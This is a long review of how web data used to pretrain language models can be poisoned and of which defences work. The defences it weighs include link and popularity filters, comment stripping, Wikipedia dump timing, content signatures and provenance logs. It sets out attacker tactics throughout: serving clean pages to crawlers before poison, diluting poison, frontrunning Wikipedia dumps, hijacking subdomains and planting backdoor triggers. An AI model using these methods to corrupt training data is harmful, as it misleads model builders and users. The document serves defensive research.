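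Popularity lists rank domains by signs of use, such as visits or name lookups. A list of the top million would be a convenient allowlist, but Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues showed in *Tranco* (2019) that outsiders could easily alter the ranks in four widely used lists. A single web request could be enough to alter a domain's rank in Alexa's list, which has since been discontinued. The team's own list, Tranco, averages several rankings over 30 days, so an attacker has to keep up the manipulation for longer.

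Even a list that nobody had manipulated would exclude most of the web. Kondrup and colleagues built monthly graphs that each contain 45 to 51 million domains, so a list of one million covers about 2% of the domains in each graph.

### Whether links predict good pages

A link filter would be easier to justify if it also improved the training text. Several studies have tested whether it does, but none added poisoned pages, so they can show how a link filter affects the quality of the text but not how well it protects a model from poisoning.

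Ostendorff scored three million pages from 532,628 hosts with ten classifiers that corpus builders use to predict whether a page is useful for training. Depending on the classifier, differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between pages on the same host accounted for the rest. The host is therefore quite informative about a page's score, which supports judging sites as well as pages.

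Links were a poor way to find the good hosts. In a simulation, a crawler could fetch only 10% of the pages. Visiting the hosts most central in the link network first collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many good pages as visiting hosts in random order. Ordering hosts by their true share of good pages, which a real crawler wouldn't have in advance, would have collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. Ordering by centrality also cut the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk) from 422 to 223.

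Language partly explains this. The classifiers were trained mostly on English text and score other languages erratically, and centrality also varies by language. Among English hosts alone, every classifier's scores rose at least slightly with centrality. Central hosts also contain many bad pages along with good ones.

Ostendorff estimated that Common Crawl left 58 million good pages unfetched in one 2024 crawl, even though it had their addresses. About 62% of these pages were on just 369,534 hosts, many of which were news publishers and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones.

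### Sampling three pages from each host

To recover such pages, Ostendorff proposed fetching three pages from each host, scoring them, and then crawling the hosts with the best samples in full. In simulations using pages Common Crawl had already collected, rather than a live crawl, this found up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. The correlation between the sample and the rest of the host was only 0.53, but that was enough to get close to the best possible result.

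The policy would improve data quality but probably make poisoning easier. A new domain with few links currently gets a small crawl allowance. Under the policy, three well-written pages could be enough to get it fully crawled, and a language model can write those in a minute. An attacker would still need a link for the crawler to find the site, but any link the crawler follows would be enough.

If the poison reads well, like the changelogs that Hu and colleagues used, the attacker doesn't need to hide it from the classifier. If it is gibberish, he can dilute it with clean pages. With 250 poison documents among 2,500 pages, the chance that three randomly chosen pages are all clean is 0.9³, or 73%. He could also watch for the crawler, which identifies itself to websites, and serve good articles for its first few requests and poison after that.

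A crawler operator could make this harder by choosing the sample at random, scoring more pages during the full crawl and stopping if the scores drop. Keeping a limit on pages from poorly linked hosts would also help, though it would exclude some of the good pages the policy is meant to find. Ostendorff suggests using centrality to find new sites and sampling to decide how much of each to fetch, but he didn't test the combination.

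### What a corpus loses without little-linked sites

The most direct evidence on dropping these sites comes from Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*. Their method, WebGraphMix, uses the centrality of 13.9 million hosts to choose training text from a corpus that had already been through the RefinedWeb filters. They trained models of 412 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens and models of 1.4 billion parameters on about 28 billion, then tested them on 23 tasks, including science questions, trivia and reading comprehension.

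The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the result for betweenness centrality first and the result for Katz centrality second. Betweenness is high for a host that lies on many of the shortest paths between other hosts. Katz centrality counts all the link paths into a host and gives longer paths less weight.

| Training text | 1.4 billion parameters | 412 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
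| Random sample | 39.8 | 32.5 |
| Central hosts only | 39.4 / 39.2 | 31.1 / 31.2 |
| Peripheral hosts only | 40.0 / 40.5 | 31.6 / 32.5 |
| Half central, half peripheral | 41.4 / 40.8 | 31.5 / 32.1 |

The larger model scored about half a point lower when trained only on central hosts than when trained on a random sample, and 1.6 to 2.0 points lower than when trained on an even mixture. Training only on peripheral hosts gave slightly better results than the random sample, most clearly on science and factual knowledge. Badoni and colleagues suggest that peripheral hosts hold specialised knowledge that central hosts lack. Their examples of central hosts are Facebook, Google and YouTube, while the peripheral examples include a dance-film company, a personal site of creative writing and workshop material on sex education.

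The evidence for the gain from 39.8% to 41.4% is limited. The even mixture didn't improve the smaller model, and three of the 23 tasks account for more than half of the gain in the larger one. One of the three is a five-choice commonsense test on which the random-sample model scored 24.1%, barely better than guessing. Each setup has only one result, so differences of half a point could easily be due to chance. The experiment provides no evidence that little-linked sites harm a model, but it doesn't measure their usefulness precisely.

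It also doesn't test the filter that a security-minded builder would probably use, which would drop the least-linked hosts and keep everything else. That would remove less text than training on central hosts alone. Benchmark scores might hardly change even if the filter removed the only website about a village, because the questions cover school science and trivia. The filter would also remove some legitimate pages because their hosts are missing from the link graph. Badoni and colleagues had to discard about 5% of their documents for this reason.

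The results for PageRank are no more encouraging. *DataComp-LM* (2024) divided its web text into five equal groups by PageRank and trained a model of about a billion parameters on each. The groups scored between 26.1 and 27.3 on the benchmark, while a random sample of all five scored 27.8, so the paper found no PageRank cutoff worth adopting. The groups may have scored lower because any narrow slice of the web lacks variety, which would fit the WebGraphMix result.

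*Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) compared ways of choosing which pages to crawl, including by inbound links. The study simulated crawls of 20 million pages on a stored graph of 900 million English pages and trained a 411-million-parameter model on each selection. A reference model was trained on pages drawn from the tenth of the whole graph that a quality classifier scored highest. Favouring pages with many inbound links produced a model that reached 69.5% of the reference model's performance, compared with 78.1% for choosing pages at random and 95.3% for following the pages with the highest classifier scores. The number of inbound links had a slight negative correlation with the classifier's score (−0.11).

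The classifier-led crawler is also easier to attack than one led by links because, as with the three-page sample, an attacker controls what his pages say and can write them to score well. Yu and colleagues found that high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages, so their crawler follows links from the highest-scoring pages first. A single high-scoring article could therefore lead it to the rest of an attacker's site.

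A builder who drops hosts with few links should therefore expect to lose pages without getting better text in return. The reason to use the filter is security. It would stop an attacker who uses a new domain with no links, but would do little against one who spends about the same on an expired domain that still has good links.

### Models that predict credibility

A more ambitious approach is to train a model to recognise untrustworthy domains from several kinds of evidence. Kondrup and colleagues built CrediBench for this purpose. It combines text from the domains' pages with monthly graphs of over a billion links each. The team tested two tasks, predicting experts' ratings of 11,520 news domains on a scale from 0 to 1 and sorting 662,575 domains into reliable and unreliable. The labels for the second task came overwhelmingly from collections of phishing and legitimate URLs.

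The best models used links and text from three months. They reduced the average error on the ratings from 0.162 to 0.107 and raised accuracy on the sorting task from 56% to 85%. Both baselines are weak. The 0.162 came from asking GPT-5-mini to judge a domain by its name, while always guessing the average rating gives 0.167. An existing method based on link features had already reached 0.145. In the sorting task, giving every domain the same label was right 53% of the time.

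The team tested the model on domains whose labels it had held back, which made up 20% of the labelled set. These domains came from the same lists as the training domains, and nobody had changed them to deceive the model. Newly created domains may not have been scored at all, because the team removed from the graph any domain with fewer than three links. A new domain would usually have too few links, so a builder would have to decide separately whether to admit it.

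Kondrup and colleagues tested whether their models still worked a month later. A model that used only links scored 73.0% in October 2024 but 47.5% on the November graph, which is worse than chance. The version trained in November fell from 74.3% to 54.0% in December. Models that also used text barely declined in November, from 81.4% to 81.2%, and lost about two points in December. The team attributes the declines to the rapid turnover of links. Most of the lasting signal apparently comes from the text, which is the part an attacker can rewrite most easily.

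Different kinds of untrustworthy site also have little in common. A model trained only on misinformation labels scored 47.1% on the full test set, which was mostly phishing sites. A poisoned site might resemble neither kind, and there are no labelled examples of poisoned sites to train on.

False positives would be a serious problem too. If the model with 85% accuracy made mistakes equally often on both classes, it would reject 15% of legitimate domains. In a monthly graph of 45 million domains, most of them legitimate, that would be more than six million sites. PREDATOR, the registration-time system, wrongly flagged 0.35% of legitimate domains.

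*AuthRank* (2025) proposes a PageRank-style credibility score to counter poisoning, though not in pretraining. It is for language models that look up documents about computer security threats before they answer. The method treats similarities in content as links, so a document gains credibility when other sources support it. This is meant to supplement checks on the text itself with evidence about its source. But an attacker could write a group of documents that support each other, as the pages in a link farm do, so the method would need some independently trusted sources to start from.

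## Poison placed on sites the attacker does not own

An attacker can get past checks on a site's age, links and credibility by posting on a site that already passes them. The most thorough estimate of how much of the attacker's text would reach a corpus comes from HalfLife, Graf and colleagues' simulation of reader comments passing from the web page to the finished corpus.

### From comment box to corpus

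HalfLife multiplies three probabilities: that a crawled page has comments, that a comment survives text extraction, and that the page then survives filtering.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first number, the team searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 snapshot for the code of known comment systems and found it on 3.4% of them. The other two numbers are the survival rates from the team's Dolma 3 test. Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, or about one crawled page in 750, though the study's introduction puts it at 0.15%.

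The filtering stage already included URL blocklists. The study doesn't report how many pages the blocklists removed, but they were unlikely to catch these pages, since most were on ordinary sites that allowed comments.

At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 186,000 pages chosen at random. But he can see which pages have comments, and if he tried only those, he would need about 6,300 (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)).

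Both figures assume that every comment gets posted and stays up. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the overall rate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. The simulation also replaced comments that were already public, so it did not account for moderators or spam filters. For ethical reasons, the team posted only to test sites on its own machines, so nobody knows how many comments real sites would have rejected. The team tested only one pipeline, and commercial laboratories may crawl and filter differently.

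It's also doubtful that 250 comments would have the same effect as the 250 poison documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Those documents each contained several hundred random tokens, while the simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words and each appeared on a page about something else.

Random text is also easy to remove by having a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, as some corpus builders do. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore a poor defence against plausible false claims.

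Using GPT-4.1 to revise comments over several rounds to get them past the filters did not significantly improve their survival, probably because the filters evaluate the whole page, most of which the attacker didn't write.

### What the comments did to models

To test the effect on models, the team mixed poison directly into the training text. Each poison text favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. The team trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's company. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate, before and after instruction tuning (later training that teaches a model to follow requests).

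| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the lowest dose, the larger models seem more vulnerable before tuning, but their training data also contained more poison. Assuming about 50 tokens per comment, 0.001% of the training text is roughly 500 comments for the smallest model and 10,000 for the largest. At HalfLife's survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 250,000 comments to get 10,000 into the corpus.

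Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. The remaining two or three points could easily be noise, because the test had only 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies. These results are for poison formatted as a chat with user and assistant labels, which a filter could spot. Poison without those labels worked about as well before tuning, but at the highest dose it had no effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model after tuning (−0.3 points).

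This is encouraging for defenders, but it may not hold for other kinds of poison. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted with 0.1% poison still worked after they turned their models into agents.

### Why advertisements fail

Advertising networks also let anyone buy space for text on reputable sites, but Graf and colleagues found that this text doesn't reach the corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. This is because the page's code fetches the advertisement only when someone opens the page in a browser, and Common Crawl doesn't run that code.

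The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most ad slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame that text extraction can't read. A few added text to the page itself, but it was all either Google's automatic topic links or stray code. A builder therefore doesn't need a domain rule against sites with this kind of advertising. The team did not test sponsored articles, which publishers approve and place on the page themselves.

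### Replies below the level of the domain

Graf and colleagues propose three defences narrower than rejecting whole sites, but they didn't measure how much poison each would stop or how much good text it would remove.

The most direct defense is comment-aware extraction, which identifies the text that visitors wrote on a page and removes it or filters it separately. If the software finds every comment, this stops the attack and keeps the article. At the 3.4% rate, it would affect about 85 million pages in a snapshot of 2.5 billion. Removing the comments would also remove readers' corrections to news stories, fixes posted under software tutorials and arguments between specialists on academic blogs. Visitors write most of the text on forums and question-and-answer sites, so a strict version of the rule would leave almost nothing there.

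The closest evidence on what is lost by excluding user-generated content comes from AI research agents, which search the live web and write reports. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube supplied 17–23% of the pages that three open agents retrieved. Dropping these pages blocked the poisoning but made the reports worse. Dropping them from a training corpus might do less harm, because the corpus has many other pages on most subjects.

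The second proposal is to give less weight to pages that let people post without an account. If the 23% share holds across the crawl, these make up about 0.8% of crawled pages, or some 19 million per snapshot. Nearly four in five of them use WordPress, so the rule would mainly affect blogs, and it would reduce the influence of the bloggers' own writing as well as the comments. If the builder halved the weight of these pages, the attacker could compensate with little effort by posting twice as many comments or registering for accounts elsewhere.

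The third is to compare snapshots and treat a page as riskier if new comments have appeared since the last crawl. But any active discussion gets new comments, so a rule that deleted them would keep old conversations and lose current ones, such as the first reports of a software bug. The underlying difficulty, according to Carlini and colleagues, is that the web has no trusted version of a page to compare with and no realistic limit on how much a legitimate page can change.

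A less strict rule would admit a comment only if a later snapshot still contains it. This would give the site's moderators a month or more to delete spam. The rule would exclude comments on pages crawled only once, and it wouldn't help on an abandoned blog, where nobody deletes spam.

Removing comments from ordinary articles and treating forums separately looks like the best of these options. It is the only one that doesn't depend on someone else noticing the poison, and it keeps the site owner's text.

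### Timed edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia would be on almost any allowlist, though anyone can edit it. Its volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but many corpora take their text from periodic official copies, called dumps. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the edit stays in the dump even if a volunteer reverses it on the site minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues use the term frontrunning for malicious Wikipedia edits timed to land just before a dump copies the article. They studied 18 months of edit records, without changing any articles, and found that the English dump copied articles in a predictable order. They conservatively estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would have ended up in it. Among 35 other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

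An attacker would have to edit every Wikipedia article to poison 6.5% of them. Poisoning even 250 articles would take about 3,800 edits, and Wikipedia would probably block him long before that. The attack better suits someone who wants to change what a model learns about a few obscure subjects.

The team suggested two defences. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker couldn't tell when to make his edit. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to reverse vandalism, so if copying took 24 hours, the share of articles protected from a single edit at a random time would be

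1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%.

The other option is to hold the dump for a day and apply any reversals that trusted editors make in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Corpus builders could also take an old dump themselves and use Wikipedia's published edit history to discard any edit that a trusted editor reversed within the following day.

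Waiting before adding new edits to the training data loses almost no legitimate writing, so it is a far better trade-off than any rule about domains. It works less well on articles that few people watch and in languages with few volunteers. It also depends on someone recognising that an edit is malicious, and a careful attacker would make changes that look reasonable.

### Site owners who serve poison by choice

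Some site owners want to poison AI systems, unlike the victims described so far. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to feed AI crawlers faulty material, including code with deliberate errors. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). At the time of that report, nobody knew how many owners would take part.

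By November, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had traced the output of Poison Fountain and two "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, they report finding 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One tarpit page from early 2025 had also reached FineWeb.

The 564 documents are more than twice the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, but nothing suggests that they share a trigger, so they are unlikely to create a backdoor. The quality filter results are more worrying. Two thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples contained fabricated facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed the filters used in building StarCoder2, a code model, compared with 95.0% of real code. These filters check a file's format, not whether the program works. Running the code or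 having a language model review it would be a more relevant test.

Data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified in Reddit communities devoted to arguments about AI. But the wider anti-AI movement has had some success with live search. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search falsely reported that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributed this partly to coordinated posts on Reddit and partly to the AI's own mistakes in combining sources. The incident is weak evidence about the poisoning of training data, because no model had to train on the posts. It does show that a domain's good reputation doesn't guarantee the accuracy of what its users post.

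Blocklists can help when the poison comes from a known address. A builder could remove all 564 documents by blocking three addresses, with almost no loss of good text. If an owner serves poison from his own long-standing site, blocking the domain also removes everything honest he has published. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) reports that some owners show decoy pages only to unwanted crawlers. A builder who checked such a site in a browser would see nothing wrong.

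Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) describes a service from the internet company Cloudflare that sends crawlers irrelevant decoy pages. The pages are based on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, so in a corpus they would waste space without teaching a model anything false.

Respecting opt-outs would probably avoid much of this material, since site owners who resent AI crawlers have good reason to bar them in robots.txt. The Lucie team's rule of removing sites that barred Common Crawl may therefore have had another accidental security benefit. Such a rule would also remove many publishers who object to crawling but have never served a decoy.

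### Hacked sites and abandoned subdomains

Criminals also add pages to sites without the owner's consent. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) examined 1.52 million domains that at least five security tools had flagged as malicious between January and May 2026. Mashood and Nabeel classed 162,129 of them (10.7%) as legitimate sites that attackers had compromised. The study doesn't estimate what share of all websites are hacked.

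The classification is also crude. A domain counted as compromised if it was at least three years old when first flagged or ranked among the 500,000 most popular sites, and nearly all of them qualified by age alone. An attacker's own domain would therefore count as compromised if the attacker had bought it at auction with an old creation date. Whether hacked or bought, almost all of these domains would pass a filter that required them to be at least three years old.

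Some hacked pages stay up for a long time. *Just Dork and Crawl* (2025) examined Indonesian websites where attackers had inserted gambling content, and found 67 pages whose owners had taken no action, possibly because they hadn't noticed. The attackers had also inserted links to 5,930 outside domains. Such links could raise the rank of an attacker's other sites, so a hacked page can both carry poison and weaken checks that rely on links.

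Abandoned subdomains are an even harder case for domain checks. An organisation may point a name such as events.example.org at a rented cloud service, then cancel the service and forget to remove the name. If someone else claims the same address at the cloud company, they control what appears under the organisation's name. Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, monitored cloud-hosted names for three years (3.1 million by the end) and found 17,698 that attackers had taken over. Victims included universities and 31% of Fortune 500 companies.

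A minimum age or a security blocklist would have let nearly all of these names through, and a popularity list about two in five:

| Check | What Frieß and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Minimum age of one year | 98.5% of the parent domains were older |
| Popularity list | 39.8% of the hijacked names belonged to ranked domains |
| Security blocklists | At least one security vendor had flagged 135 names, or 0.8% |

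More than a third of the takeovers lasted over 65 days, long enough for a monthly crawler to visit twice.

A builder can do better by judging each host separately. Even if the parent domain is 20 years old, a host that was inactive for months and then returned with thousands of pages on a new subject deserves a closer look. Frieß and colleagues looked for similar changes, but they also needed keywords, mostly from gambling and pornography, because honest owners redesign their sites too. Software articles written to poison a model wouldn't contain those words.

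A simpler option would be to limit the number of pages taken from each newly active host. The hijacked sites had an average of 31,810 pages each, so a limit of 50 would have excluded more than 99% of that spam. As with young domains, a poisoner could evade the limit by spreading pages over several hosts. The limit would also exclude most of a large archive that a university had just moved to a new subdomain, until the host had been online long enough for the builder to lift the limit.

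## Provenance records and signed content

A corpus builder usually has to guess who put a page online, because registration records hide the owner and strangers can post on other people's sites. A digital signature gives firmer evidence. The publisher's software computes it from the content with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly this content. The certificates that websites use for encrypted connections protect a page only while it travels to the reader, so they don't provide this evidence.

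The most developed system for signing media is Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces it to earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera to attach these credentials, and Adobe's programs and several image generators now do so too.

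### How a Content Credential works

Suppose a newspaper publishes a photograph. In the workflow that C2PA describes, the record grows as follows:

1. The camera collects statements about the picture, such as when and with what device the photographer took it.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the image and adds it to the statements, which ties the record to that file.
3. It signs the record with its private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
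4. It embeds the signed record, called a manifest, in the file. Some software stores the manifest online instead.
5. If an editor crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program signs a new manifest and keeps the old one as history.

The signer is normally the device or program, not the photographer. The core standard doesn't cover personal identity, though an extension lets people and organisations add it.

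A verifier then sorts the manifest into one of three states that C2PA defines. A well-formed manifest follows the required format. A valid one also has a correct signature and a certificate that was in date and has not been revoked. In a trusted one, the certificate also traces back to an authority on the verifier's trust list. C2PA supplies such a list, and users can add other authorities or individual signers. Separately, the verifier recomputes the hash to check whether the image has changed.

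The hash in that last check leaves out some bytes of the file, because the manifest sits inside the file and can't contain its own hash. Signers may also leave out other metadata. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises this as weak file integrity, since a verifier can't detect changes to the excluded bytes. This matters little to a builder who uses only the picture, but one who takes captions from the metadata could end up with text that an attacker changed after signing.

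Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes also remove manifests. C2PA's remedy is an invisible watermark or fingerprint that lets software find a stored copy of the manifest, but a re-encoded image would still fail the hash check. Some intermediaries have begun to preserve manifests. In *Preserving content provenance by integrating Content Credentials into Cloudflare Images*, Allen announced support for this across Cloudflare's network. A missing manifest is not evidence of an attack, and C2PA warns against judging a file's trustworthiness by whether it has one.

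### Signing web text

C2PA began with media files but now covers text. Version 2.4 of the standard has three methods for attaching a manifest to text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. On a web page, the manifest or a link to it goes in the HTML header. In source code, it goes in a comment. In plain text, the software appends a string of invisible characters, one for each byte of the manifest, and these characters survive copying and pasting.

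The standard reserves the plain-text method for cases where nothing else is feasible, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another software library. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) warned the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard that the method breaks the rules for the characters it uses. Most of these characters also take four bytes each, so a 10-kilobyte manifest would add almost 40 kilobytes to the text.

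The HTML method suits the web better, but a corpus builder would have to verify pages before extracting their text, because extraction discards the header and changes the text. If the page links to the manifest instead of embedding it, the crawler has to fetch the manifest too. A page whose HTML contains a new date or advertisement on every visit needs a new signature each time.

### What "signed content only" would exclude

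Nobody seems to have measured how many web pages carry a manifest. For images, the best figures come from *C2PA content credentials* by the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. In July 2026, 15 of 6,845 news images, or 0.22%, had a manifest, up from 0.09% in May. Thirteen of the 15 passed validation. Of the other two, one had changed after signing and one had an expired certificate.

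A rule that accepted only validly signed images would have excluded 99.8% of this sample. At the same rate, LAION-400M would shrink from 408 million images to about 775,000. If web pages were signed as often as news images, which is probably an overestimate, a snapshot of 2.5 billion pages would keep about 4.7 million, fewer than WebText had in 2019.

Even the 0.22% is fragile, because four of the 15 images came from the IPTC's own website. The sample also favours images likely to keep their metadata. The crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each site on a list of major news publishers and checks only each article's lead picture, according to IPTC's *About Metawatch*. In September 2026, 89.3% of the images it checked had no embedded metadata of any kind. The company IMATAG found 80% in 2018, but with a different sampling method.

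Of the 15 signed images, OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three and Canva two, so most of the signatures identified a toolmaker rather than a news publisher. A builder who kept only signed images in order to collect photographs of the real world would get a small collection, much of it from an AI company.

### When a signature would raise the attacker's price

A signature identifies a key holder and shows that nobody has altered the covered content since it was signed. An attacker can register a new domain, sign all 250 poison documents and pass both tests. A certificate the attacker made wouldn't be trusted, but the attacker may be able to get a trusted signature by running the text through a commercial signing product.

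Signatures would help more against expired domains. If the gardening club in the earlier example had signed its pages with its own key, someone who bought the lapsed domain would not have that key. A builder who had recorded the old key could reject or inspect pages signed with a new one, even if the domain had been sold at auction. This check would also flag clubs that had lost their keys or changed software, and it would fail if the key belonged to the club's software supplier.

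On sites with reader comments, a signature could make matters worse. A newspaper's software would sign the whole page, including any poison a visitor had posted, unless the newspaper separated the comments from its own text.

For new domains, identity matters only if keys are harder to get than domain names and the builder limits what each key can contribute. If a key costs c and the builder accepts at most q documents per key, placing n documents costs about

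c × n/q.

With a limit of 50 documents per key, an attacker needs five keys for 250 documents. If keys were as cheap as domains, this limit would deter the attacker no more than the page limit on young domains. If an authority charged $500 to verify a legal organisation, the five keys would cost $2,500 and the attacker would risk being identified. But every honest blogger would also have to pay $500, and people who need to write anonymously could not get a key.

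Revocation is a further obstacle for the attacker. Once someone finds a poisoned document, the authority can revoke the key that signed it, and the builder can look for other documents signed with the same key, even on domains with no visible connection. But a careful attacker would use several keys, and revocation does nothing until somebody notices the attack.

### The 2025 government guidance

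In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice on protecting AI data. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, rather than for the laboratories that train the largest models. It gives separate advice for three kinds of web-scale dataset:

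| Kind of dataset | Main concern | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Curated lists, such as LAION-2B | Someone buys an expired domain and replaces the content | Publish a hash of every item, discard mismatches at download, and re-check the sources periodically |
| Collected snapshots, such as Wikipedia's | Someone makes an edit just before the snapshot | Randomise the order, or freeze edits until reviewers have checked them |
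| Web crawls | There is no trusted curator and no original copy to hash | Rely on agreement among many websites, and avoid crawled data if you can't check it |

In their advice on crawls, the agencies call judgments about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient", echoing Carlini and colleagues. The agencies prefer consensus, such as accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites.

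That advice works poorly for text. If a document had to appear on ten domains, an attacker could buy ten for $112 and put the same 250 pages on each. Most original writing appears on only one site, so the rule would discard personal blogs and keep press releases and copied spam, the kind of repeated text that corpus builders normally remove.

The agencies also recommend Content Credentials for tracking where data came from, but acknowledge that the metadata can't show whether content is true. They want signatures that resist quantum computers, but C2PA's list of permitted algorithms does not yet include any.

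Another proposal is for suppliers to formally certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data. The NSA and its partners urge data users to consider requiring this. Certification would make someone accountable for checking, but a supplier could honestly certify a corpus with 250 poison documents that nobody had found. The agencies describe filtering at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor" and don't prescribe a method.

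The agencies suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers a small number of poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. A few months later, Souly and colleagues reported that the number of poisoned documents needed to compromise a model stays nearly constant as the training set grows, which is evidence against this recommendation.

### Records for whole datasets

Some records describe the whole dataset rather than each page. Croissant, a metadata format from the industry group MLCommons, lists a dataset's files with checksums, so users can detect replaced or damaged files. If a file is a table of image URLs, however, the checksum covers only the table, not the images. The Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, has published Data Provenance Standards with fields for a dataset's source, collection method and permitted uses. These help a buyer understand a dataset, but a single entry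 for a web crawl could cover billions of pages.

A dishonest maintainer could also send different versions to different users, each with a correct checksum. To prevent this, Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers record every URL, caption and hash in a public log, much as certificate authorities log the certificates they issue. Users could then confirm that they had received the same list as everyone else, and outsiders could watch for expired domains. They suggested similar logs for corpora that include their text and for download programs. All this remains a proposal and, like a hash check, would not detect poison that was there from the start.

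### Keeping the source of every document

A dataset builder can create the most useful record without help from publishers by storing each document's URL, fetch date and content digest. At around 150 bytes per entry, a record for 2.5 billion pages would take about 375 gigabytes, much less than the text itself.

If someone later exposes a poisoned domain, the builder can find all its documents in the corpus. The builder can use the fetch dates to remove only those collected after a change of owner, and the digests to find exact copies on other domains. Because the builder acts on evidence about one domain, this removes far less legitimate writing than any rule applied before anyone knows which domains are poisoned.

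Ordinary processing can break the provenance record. If an attacker publishes the same page on ten domains, deduplication may keep one copy and discard the other nine addresses. Removing one of those nine domains would then leave the text in the corpus, because the surviving copy lists a different source. A builder should therefore store every address in a group of duplicates. When a language model rewrites pages or another team reuses the corpus, the new version also needs a pointer to the original source.

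### Tracing poison and undoing its effects

A record of sources helps only once someone knows which document or domain to look for. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) traced a single misclassification back to the poisoned training data behind it. Their method grouped training examples by their effect on the model, then repeatedly ruled out groups that could not explain the error. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. However, they tested it on image and malware classifiers, which were far smaller than a modern language model.

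For language models, exact text search is more practical. *OLMoTrace*, by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), finds passages in a model's output that appear word for word in its training data, usually within seconds. This might catch an attack like that of Hu and colleagues, where the agent repeats a command from the poisoned text. It would be little help with a model that outputs random gibberish, unless the investigator knew the trigger and could search for it.

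Deleting poisoned documents cleans the next corpus but doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen examples without retraining the model from scratch. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) and found that they failed to remove the effects of poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget.

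Going back to an earlier saved version of the model rarely helps either. If 250 poison documents are scattered at random through the training data, the first appears on average 0.4% (1/251) of the way through, so going back to a version from before that point means repeating almost the whole run. The developer would also have to check any models trained on the poisoned model's outputs, and can't recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

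### The EU's list of domains

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, providers list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Outsiders could compare such a list with registration records and warn a provider that a listed domain has changed hands. These checks are most valuable for commercial laboratories, which otherwise disclose little about their sources. But the list omits 90% of domains, and a small poisoned site could easily be among them. It also lacks page addresses and fetch dates, so an outsider who recognises a bad domain can't tell which of its pages the provider used, or whether the provider collected them before or after the domain was sold.

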